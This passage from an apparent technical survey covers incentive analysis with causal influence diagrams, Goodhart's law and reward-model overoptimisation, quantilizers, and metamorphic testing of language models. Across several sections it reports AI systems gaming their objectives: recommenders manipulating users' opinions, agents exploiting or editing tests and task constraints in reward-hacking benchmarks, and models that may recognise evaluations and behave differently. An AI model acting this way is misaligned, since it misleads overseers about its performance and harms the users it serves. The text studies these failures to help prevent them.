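Everitt and colleagues suggest redesigning the recommender so that its score comes from a separate model that predicts how the original user would have responded. In the example, this model gives polarising posts 0.4 in the second round, as in the first. Their total score falls to 0.8, below the 1.0 for neutral posts. The posts can still change the user's opinion, but no arrow leads from the changed opinion to the score, so the recommender no longer has an incentive to change it.

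The model has to predict the original user's clicks. If developers trained it on people who had already seen a long series of polarising posts, its predictions would include the effect of those posts, and polarising users might again increase the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would receive if the user saw only that post.

Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same. If the original user gave polarising posts 0.6 clicks a round, the posts would score 1.2, and the redesigned system would show them and change the user's opinions as a side effect. Carey and colleagues also warn that when two variables act as proxies for each other, controlling one can lead to the same decisions as controlling the other, so removing the incentive on only one may achieve nothing.

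Another design breaks the path in two different places. A question-answering system that earns a reward for correct predictions might predict that a company will go bankrupt, and investors who read the prediction might cause the bankruptcy. The path runs from the answer to the state of the world and then to the reward. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which Everitt and colleagues analysed in 2019, tosses a biased coin for each question:

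- on heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero;
- on tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened and sets the reward.

On heads, the answer can affect the world but the world can't affect the reward. On tails, the reverse is true, so the system never has both the ability to influence the world and something to gain from doing so.

A single diagram covering both heads and tails would contain both arrows, and so would show a path that never operates. Everitt and colleagues say that relationships that change are hard to express in causal diagrams. Here the result is only a false alarm, which the analyst can avoid by drawing one diagram for heads and another for tails.

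### How the concepts changed

The 2019 paper defined only two kinds of incentive, an observation incentive based on value of information and an intervention incentive based on value of control. Carey and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that these definitions applied even to things a system could not observe or influence. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could do nothing to cause it. A pilot would have an observation incentive for the aircraft's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

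Their replacements, control incentives and response incentives, cover only what a system can affect or react to. The 2021 paper kept all four concepts, but restored the older names for the first two and renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives". It also gave what its authors believe is the first correct proof that the test for value of information is complete. They found that an attempt published in 1999, taken literally, would have missed the usefulness of the high school in the grade example.

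These tests cover a single decision, but an agent usually makes many. One solution is to assume a policy for all the later decisions and analyse the first. The conclusion then depends on the assumed policy as well as on the graph.

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed multi-agent influence diagrams, which assign each decision and utility to a particular agent. They also found a way to tell from the graph whether one decision-maker's best policy can depend on another's. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) calls their work the first synthesis of game theory with Judea Pearl's approach to causation. It says that later researchers refined the framework into structural causal games, which align more closely with structural causal models.

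A second agent can restore a path that the first agent's designer removed. Suppose an advertising system sends more users to the redesigned recommender whenever existing users become angrier, and the recommender's score is a total over all its users. A path now runs from the posts to users' opinions, to the advertising system's decision, to the number of users, and then to the recommender's score. A diagram of the recommender alone would omit this path.

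### Scoring only some of the effects

The recommender's redesign is a special case of a method from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The method is for "delicate" variables, such as a person's political beliefs, where designers find it hard to say what the value should be and deliberate influence could easily do harm. The designers train the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the person's beliefs, instead of rewarding the right beliefs. To calculate the score, they replace the person's actual beliefs with an estimate of what those beliefs would have been under some default behaviour.

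Farquhar and colleagues tested this on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The researchers also scored the agent as if the person always remained on the path. Under this scoring, pushing the person adds nothing to the value of the short path, so the agent's best choice is the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent can see that the way is clear, and it takes the short path, earning the 10 points that a flat ban on that path would have lost.

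Another experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

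Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate variable must be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. A single bad example can show that a variable is unstable, but they describe proof of stability as "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". An analyst can use the graph to establish that an agent gains nothing by changing people's beliefs, but also needs evidence about the people to conclude that those beliefs are safe.

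The estimate of what would have happened by default is another weak point. When the agent acts over several time steps, experiments alone can't determine the effect along the chosen paths, so the designers need extra assumptions. These are easier to justify in a simulation than in the real world.

### Who draws the diagram?

These conclusions depend on a correct graph. An extra arrow can cause a false alarm, while a missing one can hide a real incentive. Missing an arrow is the more serious error, and is similar to overlooking the air that left through the top and bottom of the box around the wing. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues mentioned a discovery that the right sequence of moves in the video game *Super Mario World* makes the game run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use this to rewrite its own score. A designer who drew the graph from the game's rules would leave out the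 arrow from the controls to the scoring mechanism.

Everitt and colleagues have two replies to this objection. In the 2021 paper, they say the causal relationships often follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective. In the 2019 paper, they say the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible graphs. The first reply is convincing for arrows into the score, since the designers wrote the scoring rule. It is less convincing for users' reactions, and it doesn't cover unintended routes through software. If a cautious analyst included every arrow that might exist for an agent with internet access, almost every variable would lie on some path to the score, and the tests would rule out very little.

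Data from ordinary use can't always show which graph is right. Suppose every user who sees polarising posts changes their opinions, and nobody else does. The new opinions might cause the extra clicks, or the posts might also create a habit of clicking, with the opinions having no effect. Both explanations fit the same records of posts, opinions and clicks, but the system has an incentive to change opinions only if the first is true. An appendix to the 2021 paper makes the same point with two abstract graphs. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to change users' opinions without changing the posts they see.

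*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, proposes a way to find the graph by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The experimenter changes how one variable responds to others and checks which policies change. For the recommender, the experimenter could build a simulation where opinions no longer affect clicks and retrain the system in it. If the system stopped choosing polarising posts, that would be evidence that the path through opinions had been driving the choice. But the experimenter has to choose the variables in advance and be able to alter the task, and retraining a large model many times is expensive.

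*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates a different step, turning a causal graph into an influence diagram. Its algorithm starts with the causal graph and a list of the variables that contribute value of their own. For each of these variables, it creates a value node and draws arrows to it from the variable and the variable's direct effects. This could prevent mistakes in the conversion, but someone still has to supply the causal graph.

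Another approach is to have the agent draw the diagram. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) instructs a language-model agent to draw a causal influence diagram of its task, consult it when choosing an action, and revise it after seeing the result. People can inspect the diagram, and it may remind the agent of a harmful consequence. It is weaker as a check on the agent, because an analyst who relied on it would have to trust the agent to report every causal path to its score.

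Researchers also use these diagrams to state safety problems precisely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. For that purpose, researchers can assume a diagram as an example, so it matters less whether anyone could draw one for a deployed system.

### What if the system has learned another goal?

Even a correct graph of the task supports predictions only if the system is good at maximising its utility. Everitt and colleagues admitted in 2019 that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but argued that it is still informative as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. Carey and colleagues assume only that the system is smart enough to do what helps it attain its goals. A weak recommender might never discover that polarising posts increase its utility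 in the second round. A stronger one is more likely to, so designers can use a path in the graph as a warning of behaviour that has not appeared in tests.

The argument is less reassuring when the graph shows no incentive, because any system, perfect or imperfect, can do harmful things that gain it nothing. Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores the variable, but others may react to it. In the grade example, two predictions for a student might have equal expected accuracy. A predictor that chose between them by gender would be as accurate as one that chose by tossing a coin.

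Goal misgeneralisation is a deeper problem, because a system may learn to pursue a goal that produced high scores in training but differs from the one its designers were rewarding. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game where the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. A diagram of the training task would correctly show reward for reaching the coin, but a reader who relied on it would mispredict what this agent would do.

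The same thing could happen to the redesigned recommender. Suppose all the users in training are steady, so their actual clicks equal the clicks that the model of the original user predicts. A system that learned to maximise actual clicks would then get a perfect score. If it later served a suggestible user and could predict that user's reactions, it would choose polarising posts, because 1.3 is more than 1.0. The designers had removed the path from their scoring rule, but a diagram of the learned goal would still contain it.

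Farquhar and colleagues say that an analysis of incentives applies to the model for which the agent is optimal. Goal misgeneralisation therefore doesn't refute the theorems, since the analyst has applied them to the wrong diagram. But this defence gives up much of the method's advantage, because the analyst has to know what goal the system learned internally to draw the right diagram. An engineer can calculate the force of a steady flow on a pipe bend without knowing the details of the flow inside it.

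A more modest defence is that the diagram can help judge training schemes instead of finished systems. Carey and colleagues recommend it for finding schemes that are likely to produce models with good properties. On this view, a designer who finds a path through users' opinions to the score has a reason to change the score before training begins. The system might still learn to manipulate people, but its training would no longer reward it for doing so.

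The experiments in *Discovering Agents* might reveal which goal a trained system has learned. Moving the coin was a simple experiment of this kind, and it worked because the researchers had thought of the far end of the level as an alternative goal. They could also test the agent on as many new levels as they liked. A deployed language model has far more possible goals to tell apart, and it might behave differently if it recognised the experiment.

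## How far can a proxy be optimised before it stops tracking the goal?

A designer who can't tell what goal a system has learned still knows what score it was trained on. That score is nearly always an imperfect proxy for what the designer wants, but optimising it can help for a while. A recommender trained lightly on clicks probably serves people better than one that picks posts at random. With more training, it runs out of easy improvements and begins to get clicks in ways nobody wanted. The designer would like to calculate in advance when to stop training.

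In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it in order to control something. Goodhart's law is now better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither wording helps determine how much pressure a measure can take before it fails.

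### Four ways to lose the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, so the tallest candidates will play better than average, but they will not be the best players available. Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact proxy can avoid this effect.

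Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system into conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal breaks down. Suppose the quality of an answer is *L* − *L*²/20, where *L* is its length in hundreds of words, and raters have seen only answers of up to 200 words. In that range, a straight line that predicts 0.9 points per hundred words fits almost perfectly. At 2,000 words the line predicts a quality of 18, but the true quality is zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some of their optimised language models wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. The relation can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low above the speed they were designed for, so the damage is greater than the reading would normally indicate.

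Causal Goodhart depends on how someone raises the proxy. A university that admits pupils with high grades gets pupils who have learned more, but a teacher who alters the grades raises the same proxy without anyone learning more. Well-meant interventions can also fail. For example, a planner who builds many windmills where the records show strong wind may slow the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding them. Even without a reward, an agent that knows which measure a regulator will use can promote options that score well and also suit its own purposes, and the regulator will then choose them.

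*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart hardly resembles what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. It also points out that the adversarial category concerns agents, while the regressional and extremal ones concern statistics. This mixture matters for calculating when to stop optimising, because each effect depends on different information. An analyst can work out the regressional effect from the size and shape of the noise. The extremal effect depends on how the proxy behaves where there is no data, and the adversarial effect depends on what another agent wants and can do.

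### When the error is ordinary noise

Suppose a model writes many answers to a question. Each has a goal score, which nobody can see, and a proxy score equal to the goal score plus an error. The goal scores and the errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

An answer with a proxy score of 4 could have a goal score of 0 and an error of 4, or a goal score of 2 and an error of 2. Under a bell curve, the likelihood of a value *x* is proportional to e<sup>−*x*²/2</sup>, so the likelihood of the first combination is proportional to e<sup>−8</sup> and that of the second to e<sup>−4</sup>. Two moderately unusual values are about 55 times as likely as one very unusual value. The best estimate of the goal score is 2.

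Gao and colleagues give the general formula. With both means at zero, it is

expected goal = proxy × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

If the errors had a variance of 3, a proxy score of 4 would predict a goal score of only 1. The proxy score is too high by a constant factor, which a designer can correct for. Higher proxy scores still predict higher goal scores, without limit, so the designer has no reason to stop optimising the proxy.

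### When large errors are less rare

That conclusion depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which statisticians call the tail of the distribution. Take a simpler case where half of the answers are good, with a goal score of 1, and half are bad, with a goal score of 0. The designer accepts only answers whose proxy score reaches some threshold. The table shows what percentage of the accepted answers are good for three kinds of error:

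- normal errors, with mean 0 and variance 1;
- exponential errors, where the chance of an error above *x* is e<sup>−*x*</sup>;
- power-law errors, which are always at least 1, and where the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³.

| Proxy threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
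| 101 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To reach a threshold of 11, a good answer needs an error of at least 10 and a bad one needs an error of at least 11. With normal errors, the second is tens of thousands of times rarer than the first, so nearly all the accepted answers are good. With power-law errors, the chances are almost the same, at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,331. The proxy then mostly selects for large errors, which good and bad answers are about equally likely to have. At a threshold of 2, though, the power-law proxy looks like the best of the three, so a designer who tried only mild selection would have no warning of this failure.

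El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results about selecting by a proxy when goal scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the proxy's errors are exponentially distributed, selection eventually stops raising the average goal score but does not lower it. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law, the average goal score rises, peaks, and falls back to where it would have been with no selection, which they call the strong form.

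They also derive a rough rule for power-law errors, based on the correlation between proxy and goal, which is 1 when the two move together perfectly. With a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent of options is unsafe. Safely selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't apply if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. In that case, the highest proxy scores come from options that are exceptional on the goal, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

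Heavy-tailed errors may be common where a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose designers underestimated how far its recommendations would shift users' tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the proxy and the goal was 0.8. But the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal, when the best available score was 56,539. They say this simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

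The results so far assume that the size of the error does not depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case without that assumption, in which selection drives the expected goal down without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, so an auditor who measured only their mean and variance would find nothing wrong. However, extreme errors are more common at very low levels of the goal.

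Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence. In the first, the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising with the proxy, even though the correlation between them falls towards zero among the highest-scoring options. They call this case benign, so a vanishing correlation is not by itself a reason to stop optimising the proxy.

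In the second case, options with a low goal score tend to have larger errors, and selection pushes the goal score to its minimum. Lighter tails make this worse, which reverses the usual pattern. Suppose the average goal score is 1 before selection, and the designer accepts only options with proxy scores above 100. If the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*², the average goal score drops to about 0.0001. If it falls as 1/*x*³, the average drops to about 0.000001.

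### A budget for distance

A modest sample of errors rarely contains the extreme ones that would reveal a heavy tail. Designers therefore often limit how far optimisation moves the policy, which they can measure.

The usual measure of how far optimisation has moved a policy is KL divergence, in nats. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over all possible outputs, weighted by their new probabilities. If a policy used to give two answers equally often and now always gives the first, it has moved by ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats.

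Best-of-*n* sampling optimises a language model without any training. The model writes *n* answers, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this moves the policy by at most

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

nats, whatever the proxy is. For *n* = 16 the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Many earlier papers had treated the formula as the exact distance, but it can be far too high when a model often repeats itself. A model with only two possible answers, both equally likely, never moves by more than 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

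Best-of-*n* sampling also has a more useful limit. It can return instructions for making a poison, for example, only if at least one of the *n* answers contains them, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance for a single answer. If the model writes such instructions once in a million answers, best-of-16 returns them at most 16 times in a million, even if the proxy gives them the highest score.

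A cap on KL divergence alone allows much more. Another policy could stay within 1.84 nats and still give the poison instructions in about 16 percent of its answers. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while one probability grows many times over, if the policy changes little else.

If goal scores are normally distributed under the starting policy, KL divergence still gives a good limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no policy within *K* nats can raise the average goal score by more than √(2*K*) standard deviations. For 1.84 nats this is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 with a perfect proxy achieves about 1.77. The same proof works for losses, so the average can't fall by more than 1.92 either. An analyst who trusted the assumption of normality could calculate both limits from the KL divergence, without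 knowing anything about the proxy. But a normal distribution assigns almost no probability to the rare disasters that worry the analyst most.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how this kind of budget fails when errors have a heavy tail. To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually start with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy.

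Suppose the starting policy gives a useless answer with probability 1/*t*³, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer *t*. A new policy gives the answer with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average reward by about 10.

- If *t* is 1,000, the new policy gives the useless answer 1 percent of the time and has moved by about 0.15 nats.
- If *t* is 1 million, it gives the useless answer once in 100,000 times and has moved by about 0.0003 nats.

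In the second case the average reward has still risen by 10, but the policy is no more useful than at the start. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, such policies exist however high the average reward and however small the distance. With a thin tail, the distance would have to be much larger. If the chance of a score of 1,000 were about e<sup>−500,000</sup>, as under a bell curve, raising it to 1 percent would take about 5,000 nats.

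The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the penalty raises the goal without limit if the goal and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the goal has no ceiling. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found approximately normal scores, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that would fool one of the models. Using the best such input 1 percent of the time would have moved a policy by 13.35 nats but raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

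This is decent evidence that the trick would not have worked on those models. It is weaker evidence about the reassuring theorem, which assumes independence, because that assumption seems to fail in practice. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has. They recommend rewards with a light tail or an upper limit to rule out the catastrophic case.

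### Choosing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a method that limits the probabilities directly. Her concern, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, was a system told to win money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A system that always picks the plan with the highest expected winnings might pick one that does. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, works in three steps:

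1. Start from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans that ordinary human traders would make.
2. Rank the plans by the proxy and keep the top fraction *q*, measured by probability.
3. Choose at random among the plans that are left, in the same proportions as before.

If *q* is 1 percent, every plan the quantilizer keeps becomes 100 times as likely, and every other plan becomes impossible. In general, no plan's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/*q*. The expected cost is the sum, over all plans, of probability times cost. If no cost is negative, then

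expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

Suppose human traders' plans cause an average of £50 of damage to other people. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 percent of these plans causes at most £5,000 of damage on average. The average reaches £5,000 only if all the damaging plans are in that top 1 percent.

This argument requires that costs are never negative, because otherwise benefits could cancel out harms in the average. If one plan does £1 million of damage and an equally likely plan does £1 million of good, the base average is zero. A limit of a hundred times that average is also zero, yet the quantilizer could keep only the damaging plan.

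The quantilizer bound is one of the closest counterparts in AI alignment to a control-volume result. Like the ceiling on a propeller's efficiency, it holds for a whole class of systems with different internal workings. The analyst doesn't need to know how the proxy works, why a plan scored well, or even which harm to worry about, because the inequality holds for every non-negative cost. Calculating the bound requires only *q* and the expected cost of the base distribution.

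The second of these is the difficult one, because someone has to know that the base distribution is safe. Human traders may be a reasonable base for trading, since they have a long record. For a language model, the obvious base is the model before optimisation, which is itself a trained system. Most of the evidence about its safety would come from tests, and the model might recognise them as tests.

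The bound also weakens quickly over a series of choices. If a quantilizer chooses each of ten steps separately from the top tenth, the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of 10 at each step, or 10 billion over all ten. The designer could instead apply the method once to whole ten-step plans, but would then need a base distribution of whole plans known to be safe.

Making a quantilizer more capable also weakens its safety guarantee. If only one human plan in a billion would achieve what the designer wants, *q* has to be about one in a billion before the quantilizer is likely to choose it, which raises the limit on expected cost to a billion times the base cost. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks people can already do fairly well, but offer little protection on tasks almost nobody can do.

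### Curves from an experiment

In 2022, Gao and colleagues directly measured the point at which a proxy stops tracking the goal. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices, and then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies. At each stage they could see both the proxy score and the gold score.

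The gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-*n* sampling: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Reinforcement learning here means adjusting the model's parameters to raise the proxy score. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy model and the method. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5 (6.25 nats). At *d* = 5 (25 nats), all of the improvement has been lost.

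Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxy models gave higher peaks, and *β* shrank smoothly as they grew, so a developer could predict the peak for a proxy of a new size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

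They use the four mechanisms to interpret the two constants. Regressional noise reduces the initial slope, *α*, but if the noise is normal and independent, it cannot make the gold score fall. They therefore attribute most of the fall, and so most of *β*, to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy model was trained on.

The experiment also showed a weakness of KL divergence as a budget. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-*n* for a similar change in the gold score, so a safe limit in nats for one method does not carry over to another. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance and only made training stop earlier.

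Gao and colleagues gave two warnings about their formulas. First, the gold model is a substitute for people, so the curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want. Second, the language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They expected that more capable systems might one day do so, and that the curves might then no longer hold, so they advised caution about extrapolating.

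### Stopping without seeing the goal

Using these curves requires finding the peak, which normally means measuring the goal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues found a stopping rule that needs less information about the goal. They studied problems where each policy is a point in a region with flat walls, and where the proxy and the goal each increase steadily in one direction.

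Suppose the proxy increases to the north, and the designer knows only that the goal increases in some direction within 30 degrees of north. Any small step less than 60 degrees from north then improves the goal, because it is less than 90 degrees from the goal's direction. Training moves north until it meets a wall, then can only slide along the wall at, say, 70 degrees from north. The proxy still rises, but the goal's direction might be 100 degrees from the direction of travel. The designer should therefore stop at the wall, since going further could make the goal fall.

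This rule guarantees that optimisation never makes the goal worse, though it may miss improvements if the goal lies on the favourable side. Like the quantilizer bound, it uses a single number in place of knowledge of the goal, here the largest possible angle between goal and proxy. Nobody knows that angle for a language model's reward, and the region would have a very large number of dimensions.

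### Have the curves held?

In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated a version of Gao's experiment with newer models. They wanted to know how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe as neatly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and returned the best of up to 8,192 answers.

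Their theory extends the limit of √(2*K*) standard deviations. If people have compared only some of the possible answers, a policy can't reliably pick out good ones among the rest. This gives

gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the goal scores and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so moving further than 8.7 nats cannot raise the ceiling. Data raises it very slowly. With *p* = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by less than 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a large budget and plenty of data, an optimised policy can achieve at least about 70 percent of the maximum gain.

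In the experiment, the peak grew roughly as the square root of ln *M*, and this formula accounted for between 95 and 99 percent of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in most of the tests and slightly better in two, so the results are weaker evidence for the square root than those percentages suggest. The theory describes the best gain a policy can achieve, so it doesn't predict how steeply the goal falls after the peak. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the theory with human preferences or with a policy they trained.

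So the broad pattern has held for newer models in the kind of experiment that produced it. Measurements of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring method, look much less orderly.

*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs containing a good answer and an answer designed to exploit a weakness. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. One model did so in only 21 percent of the pairs where the bad answer left out expressions of uncertainty. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most categories than some with 3 or 8 billion. Gao found smooth improvement with size among proxies that shared a design and training data, but this pattern evidently doesn't carry over to models from different developers.

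*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often agents that use software tools exploit their tasks. The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to change a task's constraints to succeed at it. A measured rate of zero is stronger evidence when there are more attempts, but even 300 independent attempts without an exploit would be compatible with a true rate of 1 percent.

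*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing, highlights the comparison in these results between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, a sibling with less reinforcement learning and an exploit rate of 0.6 percent. Best-of-16 sampling from a policy with that rate could raise it to at most 9.6 percent, which is too little to explain the gap between the two models. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models. It warns against combining rates from different tests, because they depend on whether the model could see the scoring code and on what the testers counted as an exploit.

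*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports that warning. It planted exploits in 21 text-based games and found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Rates varied widely even among games with the same type of exploit, partly because some exploits were easier to find.

These results don't refute Gao's curves, because they measure a rate of exploits rather than a gold score at a given distance, but they do make the curves hard to apply to agents. The formulas describe a gradual loss as answers drift away from familiar ones. An agent that discovers it can edit a test may go from an honest attempt to a perfect but meaningless score in one step. A causal influence diagram could show in advance that such a route to the score exists, but not when an agent will find it.

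For now, a developer who uses best-of-*n* sampling with a fixed reward model can fit *α* and *β* to choose a sensible *n*. A developer training an agent that can access its own scoring code has no comparable formula, so they have to look for exploits in each new environment.

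## Which properties of behaviour can be checked without knowing the right answer?

A developer can sometimes show that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance that a bridge will need repairs within one year and a 20 percent chance that it will need them within two. Nobody knows the true chances, but the second can't be lower than the first, so at least one answer is wrong.

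A behavioural invariant is a relation among a system's inputs and outputs that should hold whatever happens inside. An analyst can check it from outside, as an engineer checks a balance. But water can't break the momentum law, while a trained system can break a behavioural invariant, so the analyst needs evidence that the system obeys it. That evidence comes in three kinds:

- Testing shows that the invariant held for the inputs someone tried.
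- A statistical certificate covers a whole range of inputs, with a small known chance that unlucky sampling has made it false.
- A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, and those assumptions usually include a model of how the system and its surroundings change.

### Testing without an answer key

In software testing, a "test oracle" is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Testers often lack a practical one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed working without one by building new test cases from old ones. A metamorphic relation links a change in the input to the change that should follow in the output.

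The sine function gives a simple example, because sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* for every angle *x*. Suppose a program mistakenly treats radians as degrees. It returns 0.0175 for *x* = 1 and 0.0374 for π − 1. These results should be equal, so a tester can tell the program is faulty without knowing the sine of 1.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network whose links run both ways. Checking that no shorter route exists is hard in a large network, but a tester can easily swap the start and the destination, run the program again, and see whether the length stays the same.

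Another example is a faulty program for solving simultaneous equations. It solved one set of three equations correctly, so substituting the answer back into them did not reveal the fault. Given the same equations with two of them swapped, the program reported that they had no solution.

A wrong program can also pass. For example, a program that always returns 0 satisfies sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*. A tester could add the relation sin²*x* + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1, which that program fails, but one that always returns 0.7071 would pass both tests to four decimal places. Each new relation rules out more wrong programs, but passing them all doesn't prove that the program under test is right.

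For language models, the relations are less exact. A typical one is that paraphrasing a question should not change the answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 relations to three models, using about 550,000 groups of related inputs. On average, the models violated a relation in 18 percent of the groups. GPT-4 did best, at 14 percent. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the same work, reports that only about 62 percent of 937 violations that people checked by hand were real faults, because language is ambiguous and some of the inputs treated as equivalent were not. If that share is typical, about 11 percent of the groups exposed a real fault.

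Those models are now several generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The false alarms are likely to persist, and so is the difficulty of tracing a failure to its cause, which the overview also raises. A failed test in ordinary software leads a programmer to a faulty piece of code, but in a language model the cause may be spread over billions of parameters.

### Betting against a forecaster

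The rules of probability give relations with no such ambiguity. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.60 and "not A" a probability of 0.55. If the forecaster treats these numbers as fair prices, they will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if A happens and 55p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.15 and return exactly £1, so the forecaster loses 15p whether or not A happens.

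A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a finite set of forecasts if and only if the forecasts fit some probability distribution. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee for each unit staked. Here the bettor would sell half a ticket of each kind, for a profit of 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, because lowering both probabilities by 0.075 gives 0.525 and 0.475, which sum to 1.

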